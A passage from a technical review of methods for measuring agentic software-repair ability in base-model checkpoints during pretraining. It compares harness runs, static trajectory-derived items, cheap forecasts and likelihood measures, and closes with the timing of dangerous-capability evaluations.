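Some of the smaller changes between checkpoints may be noise. With 4,000 attempts per checkpoint on the same tasks, the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard error from random sampling of up to 0.7 points when both score around 10%, and up to 1.0 point when both score around 30%. Only the gains within stages 1 and 3 are well above these standard errors, unlike the gains within stages 2 and 4 and the 0.7 points that stage 5 added.

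### Interface skill and task skill

A single success rate combines two abilities, operating the harness and doing the task. Qin and colleagues measured these abilities separately and found that both improved, but at different times.

By the end of stage 2, the harness could parse 99.4% of the model's turns, up from 88.8% a stage earlier, and 97.1% of its tool calls were valid. The model had not been trained on any agent trajectories, so its ability to use the interface probably came from the instruction data in stage 2. Each episode began with three well-formed steps from another model, and these rates may not hold without them. Only 36.3% of the model's trajectories produced a patch that could be applied to the code.

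In stage 3, the interface measures had little room left to improve, but the share of trajectories with an applicable patch rose to 63.9%. The model ran tests in 65.6% of trajectories, and repeated commands and abnormal endings became much rarer. Pass@1 grew by a factor of 2.69, which is the product of a 1.76-fold rise in the share of trajectories with an applicable patch and a 1.53-fold rise in the share of those patches that were correct.

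Reporting valid tool calls and solved tasks separately shows a developer whether to repair the harness or change the training data. It also prevents a gain in formatting from being mistaken for a gain in software repair. A developer who tracked only valid tool calls would have thought the work was nearly finished after stage 2, while tracking only solved tasks would have revealed a weak agent but not what to fix.

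Even an applicable patch is only a rough sign of task skill. After stage 3, the model edited source files on its own in 42.9% of trajectories, about 21 points below the share with an applicable patch. So in at least a fifth of trajectories, the patch contained no such edit and may have contained only a new script to reproduce the bug.

### Trajectories or longer context?

The trajectory data may not explain all of the jump in stage 3, because the context length also grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at that point, as Qin and colleagues note. They ran the stage 2 checkpoint beyond its trained length with YaRN, a method for stretching a model's context window, and a model stretched this way may use distant text less well.

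With the reference prefix, the model's own text and long test logs, many episodes must have been longer than the sequences the stage 2 model was trained on, so it may have failed some of them because it couldn't read the record.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model from Tencent whose developers extended its context to 128,000 tokens before training it mainly on trajectories. After the same post-training, the version with the trajectory stage solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12.4% for the version without it. Longer context cannot explain that gain. However, the version with the higher score also trained on up to 340 billion more tokens, and the comparison doesn't show what the same amount of other data would have done.

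The Youtu-LLM paper also reports that trajectories helped more after long-context training than before it. If the two reinforce each other, part of the stage 3 jump comes from their combination. Separating the effects would take at least two extra training branches from the end of stage 2, one with long documents but no trajectories and one with trajectories cut to 8,000 tokens. The existing records allow a check without new training. If the stage 3 model improved as much on tasks where both models' episodes stayed short as it did overall, context length was probably not the main cause.

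### Is an agent run more sensitive than ordinary benchmarks?

The conventional score in the table averages tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. It barely moved in the last third of stages 1, 3 and 4, while pass@1 in ASAP rose each time. The pattern reversed in stage 2, which fits that stage's focus on data for the skills that conventional tests measure. Qin and colleagues conclude that ASAP is substantially more sensitive to agentic progress.

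This is well supported for stage 3, where the agent score rose by more than four points and the conventional average by less than a tenth of a point. For the other stages, the comparison needs the sampling error of both scores. An average over many thousands of questions can be precise enough that a 0.25-point rise reflects a real change, while a 1.1-point rise in ASAP may be noise. An average can also stay flat because its parts move in opposite directions, so it would be fairer to compare the agent score with the code tests alone than with the whole suite.

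### Questions cut from trajectories

Static questions avoid the harness altogether. *APTBench* turns successful trajectories into 5,982 items that a base model can answer in one short completion. There are 3,727 on software engineering and 2,255 on web research. The construction has three steps:

1. Take a successful trajectory and cut it after step T.
2. Use the plan or command at step T + 1 as the correct answer.
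3. For a plan, add wrong options, either from later steps or written by a language model that damages the correct answer. For a short command, ask the model to write it and require an exact match.

In one multiple-choice item about fixing a bug, the right answer is to rerun the reproduction script to see whether the problem is gone. The wrong options, which come from later in the same trajectory, are to make a certain method return correct integers and to check whether the changes affect other tests. Checking other tests at that point would also be sensible, so a model that prefers it is marked wrong even though it might do just as well when run as an agent. Exact matching has the same problem when two different commands do the same thing.

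Further items test narrower skills, such as finding the faulty lines in a file or choosing the patch that works.

Such items are useful to the extent that they predict later performance. General benchmarks predict it poorly, according to *APTBench*. Six models within two points of one another on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. Base models' scores on the new items correlated strongly and positively with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the correlation was stronger when items that need very long contexts were excluded.

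These correlations compare finished models from different developers, which differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. They are also easy to upset. *Youtu-LLM* reports both kinds of score for four small models:

| Model | APTBench code items, base model | SWE-bench Verified, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41.9 | 5.7 |
| Youtu-LLM 2B | 37.9 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.1 | 0.6 |
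| SmolLM3 3B | 24.3 | 7.2 |

The base model that scored best on the static items ranked third as an agent, and the one that scored worst ranked second. Differences in post-training may explain this, but even so, the static score did not predict how well the models would work as agents after it.

Static tests can also produce misleading zeros. On the items that require the next command in a bug fix, the GLM-4.5 base model never gave an exact match, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air did on 27%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to lack the skill entirely, so the cause is probably the form of its answers. Partly because of this zero, GLM-4.5 averaged 40.3% on the software items, slightly below Qwen3-30B-A3B's 41.6%. But when both models ran as agents in ASAP, GLM-4.5 solved more than twice as many tasks.

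Some item types hardly separate models. On items where the model must choose a test that reproduces a bug, 14 models ranging from 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters all scored between 21% and 29%. These items make up more than a quarter of the software set.

In 2025, *APTBench* described end-to-end agentic testing of base models as "not feasible". A year later, eight of its nine authors published ASAP, which tests base models this way. Better base models are only part of the reason, since GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B appear in both studies and solved 16% and 7% of SWE-bench Verified with ASAP. The aids in the harness are probably the main reason, because Yu and colleagues still got mostly zero scores when they gave models only the task statement. They describe existing tests as either too agentic for a base model to run or not agentic enough to predict its later performance. Their replayed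 trajectories are meant to avoid both problems.

### Forecasts from a hundred ordinary questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predict a model's agentic score without using any agentic material. They started with almost 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and the answers of 14 released models whose agentic scores they already knew. They then selected 100 questions for each agentic benchmark, partly by how closely success on a question followed the agentic score. The forecast is a weighted sum:

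predicted agentic score = w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + … + w_100 × x_100

Here x_i is the model's result on question i, and w_i is a weight fitted to the known models. With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agentic scores by luck. To guard against this, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score.

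The method's average error over four agentic benchmarks was 3.8 points, and it ordered 84% of model pairs correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, its error was smaller, at 2.1 points, but it ordered only 79% of pairs correctly. This suggests that the models' true scores were close together, as they often are for leading models. Neighbouring checkpoints also have similar scores, so ranking accuracy matters more during a run.

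The forecast's main attraction is its low cost, which is less than 1% of the cost of a full agentic evaluation. Song and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly $600 for a single pass over all 500 tasks.

Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor training checkpoints, but they warn that its error may grow for models unlike those used to calibrate it. Base checkpoints are very unlike the 14 calibration models, which were all post-trained. Song and colleagues also classify every selected question as requiring instruction following, so a base checkpoint could fail many of them for reasons that post-training would remove. Of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, although the benchmark itself contains only text. Those 65 questions separate leading models well, but a text-only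 checkpoint cannot answer them.

A developer could recalibrate the method on base checkpoints, but would first have to run many of them as agents. The forecast would then save money only in later pretraining runs with similar models and data.

### How probable does the model find good work?

A tester can also measure how well a checkpoint predicts a record of good work, without generating anything. The usual unit is bits per byte:

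bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × (sum over all tokens of log2 P(token | preceding text))

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes values comparable between models that split text into different tokens. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) tracked bits per byte on held-out agent trajectories through the pretraining and mid-training of a model for command-line agents, along with tests of single abilities. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses it to compare three of DeepSeek's base models on held-out sets. The newest had the lowest value on every set, although it activates far fewer parameters than the largest of the three.

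The measure responds to small changes because every token contributes, whereas an agent run yields only one success or failure per attempt. But it gives most weight to whatever fills most of the record. Suppose a trajectory has 40,000 bytes and 30 steps. If a checkpoint learns the markup and saves 20 bits per step, the value falls by 600 / 40,000, or 0.015 bits per byte. If it learns to identify the bug, and the probability of the correct fix rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, it saves about 9 bits and the value falls by only 0.0002, about 67 times less than for the markup.

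Leaving tool-call markup out of the score, as Yu and colleagues do, removes part of this imbalance. But the checkpoint still always continues from another agent's correct steps, never from its own mistakes. Both base models that Qin and colleagues studied in detail recovered poorly from failed tests, and measuring likelihood on successful records would largely miss this weakness.

Likelihood can also be measured on plain code. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared three open models to choose a base for its coding agent. The tests measured factual coding knowledge, the ability to reconstruct a file after many edits, and how well each model predicted Cursor's private code, which no outside model should have seen in training. DeepSeek V3.2 did best at predicting the code and reconstructing files, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which led on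 coding knowledge, because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

The team left agentic benchmarks out of this choice because it had found them less predictive of final performance. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning can drastically change agentic and long-horizon abilities. This is a serious objection to choosing a base model by its agent score, and it is consistent with the large difference that post-training made between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5. The objection is weaker against using ASAP as a diagnostic tool, because a developer who wants to know why a checkpoint fails needs to see its behaviour, even if later training will change it.

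Cursor also tested whether likelihood predicts the result of reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on more code at three levels of compute, then gave each version the same small SFT and the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after SFT reached higher reward. This is encouraging, but three versions of one model are weak evidence. Almost any other measure that improves with training would have shown the same relation.

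### Cost, sensitivity and blind spots

| Measurement | Work for one checkpoint | Sensitivity | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run with ASAP | 4,000 attempts, up to 120,000 generated steps | Differences of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified | Skills that the harness hides or supplies |
| *APTBench* | 5,982 short answers, some after very long prompts | Good between very different models, unclear between checkpoints | Recovery from the model's own errors |
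| Forecast by Song and colleagues | 100 short answers | 79% of pairs in the right order on SWE-bench Verified | Models unlike those used for calibration |
| Likelihood of trajectories or code | One reading of each text, no generation | Very small changes | Whether a small change matters for the task |

Testing ASAP's nine checkpoints could have taken more than a million generated steps, so few developers would repeat the full test every few days. Likelihood takes little enough compute to measure at every checkpoint. Developers can use it to find when something changed, then run the agent on checkpoints from before and after that point to find out what changed. Using fewer tasks or attempts would also reduce the compute needed for agent runs, but a quarter of the attempts would double the standard error, and a two-point gain would no longer stand out from the noise.

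To run such likelihood tests, outside evaluators such as regulators or independent laboratories need either the model's weights or an interface that returns the probability of every token in a given text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports comparing mainly DeepSeek's own base models because other companies' model interfaces did not allow these tests.

### When pretraining includes agents' records

All these measurements become harder to interpret when a developer trains the base model on trajectories, as happened with *Youtu-LLM*. Its developers produced 200 billion tokens of trajectory data, including 70 billion on code and 60 billion on web research. They took trajectories from several agent programs, including OpenHands, and checked the JSON and XML in the tool calls. Trajectories made up about 60% of the data in the last pretraining stage.

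The developers call the result a base model, which fits the usual definition because instruction tuning came later. But it had already been trained on many complete agent episodes, including conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. SFT on trajectories uses similar data and the same next-token objective, and differs mainly in the amount of data and the name of the stage.

An agentic test of such a model partly measures how well it learned to imitate agents, much as a test after light tuning would, so it no longer shows what ordinary text teaches. The result still helps a developer predict how the finished product will perform. But comparing it with an older base model's result is misleading unless the tester states how much trajectory data each model was trained on and in which formats. The same applies to comparing checkpoints from before and after the stage 3 boundary in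 Qin and colleagues' run.

Training on agent trajectories also makes benchmarks built from trajectories less reliable. The Youtu-LLM team used APTBench, which comes from the same company's laboratory, to track the last stage of training. The average score rose by about 14% relative to its starting level, with much of the gain in the first 34 billion tokens. But the training data included exercises in finding faults, writing patches and judging tests, which are similar to the skills the benchmark tests. Both the benchmark and the training data also drew on SWE-smith, a collection of software-repair environments and trajectories. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with similar material.

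The results after post-training are better evidence because they come from complete agentic tasks. Across six benchmarks, the trajectory stage raised scores by an average of 14.4% relative to the version without it. The developers regard this as a perfect match with the gain on APTBench, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the individual changes ranged from a 2% fall on BFCL to a 43% rise on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is solid. With eight attempts per task, the share of solved tasks rose from 26.2% to 33.4%, so the extra stage did more than make the model repeat its existing successes reliably.

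### Safety decisions during a run

A developer who tests for dangerous abilities during pretraining can raise a false alarm when only the model's formatting has improved, or miss an ability that the harness hides.

The change from stage 1 to stage 2 in Qin and colleagues' run shows how a rise in parsable turns could be mistaken for the sudden appearance of a new skill. If a strict harness ended each episode at the first turn it could not parse, and errors were independent, that rise would lift the share of 30-step episodes that run to the end from about 3% to about 84%. The success rate on a long task that the model already knew how to do could then rise from almost nothing to a high value between two checkpoints. Under the more tolerant ASAP, the number of solved tasks rose only modestly between those stages.

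To check a sudden jump in score, a tester can compare the share of parsable turns before and after it and rerun the earlier checkpoint with a more lenient parser. If the earlier checkpoint's score now matches the later one's, the model already had the ability. That eases concern about how fast the model is improving, but not about how dangerous it is, because it was capable earlier than anyone had noticed.

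The opposite mistake is to treat a score of zero as proof of safety. If a model fails all of 4,000 attempts, its average success rate in that harness is very probably below 0.1%. That bound doesn't apply to the same weights in another harness or after tuning, as the zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model showed. A zero is most ambiguous when the harness can parse few of the model's turns. If it can parse nearly all of them, the zero points to a weakness at the task itself, but tuning may still remove that weakness.

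OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations during training, but their timing also matters. In Qin and colleagues' run, a test at the end of stage 2 would have shown a 10% success rate, which more than doubled before stage 3 was complete. Tests at equal intervals of compute could miss such a change for weeks. A better schedule adds a test shortly after every change in the data mixture or context length, and leaves a safety margin for any trajectory training still to come.

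The measurements that take less compute are harder to use for dangerous abilities than for software repair. Trajectory likelihood, static items and reference prefixes all require a record of some agent completing the task. For the most worrying tasks, such a record may not exist, or may be too dangerous to store and share. A forecast from ordinary questions requires earlier models with known scores on the dangerous task, and it can't be calibrated if they all scored zero. For these abilities, a developer has to run the checkpoint as an agent on safer tasks that need the same skills, and tune a few checkpoints first, as METR recommends.
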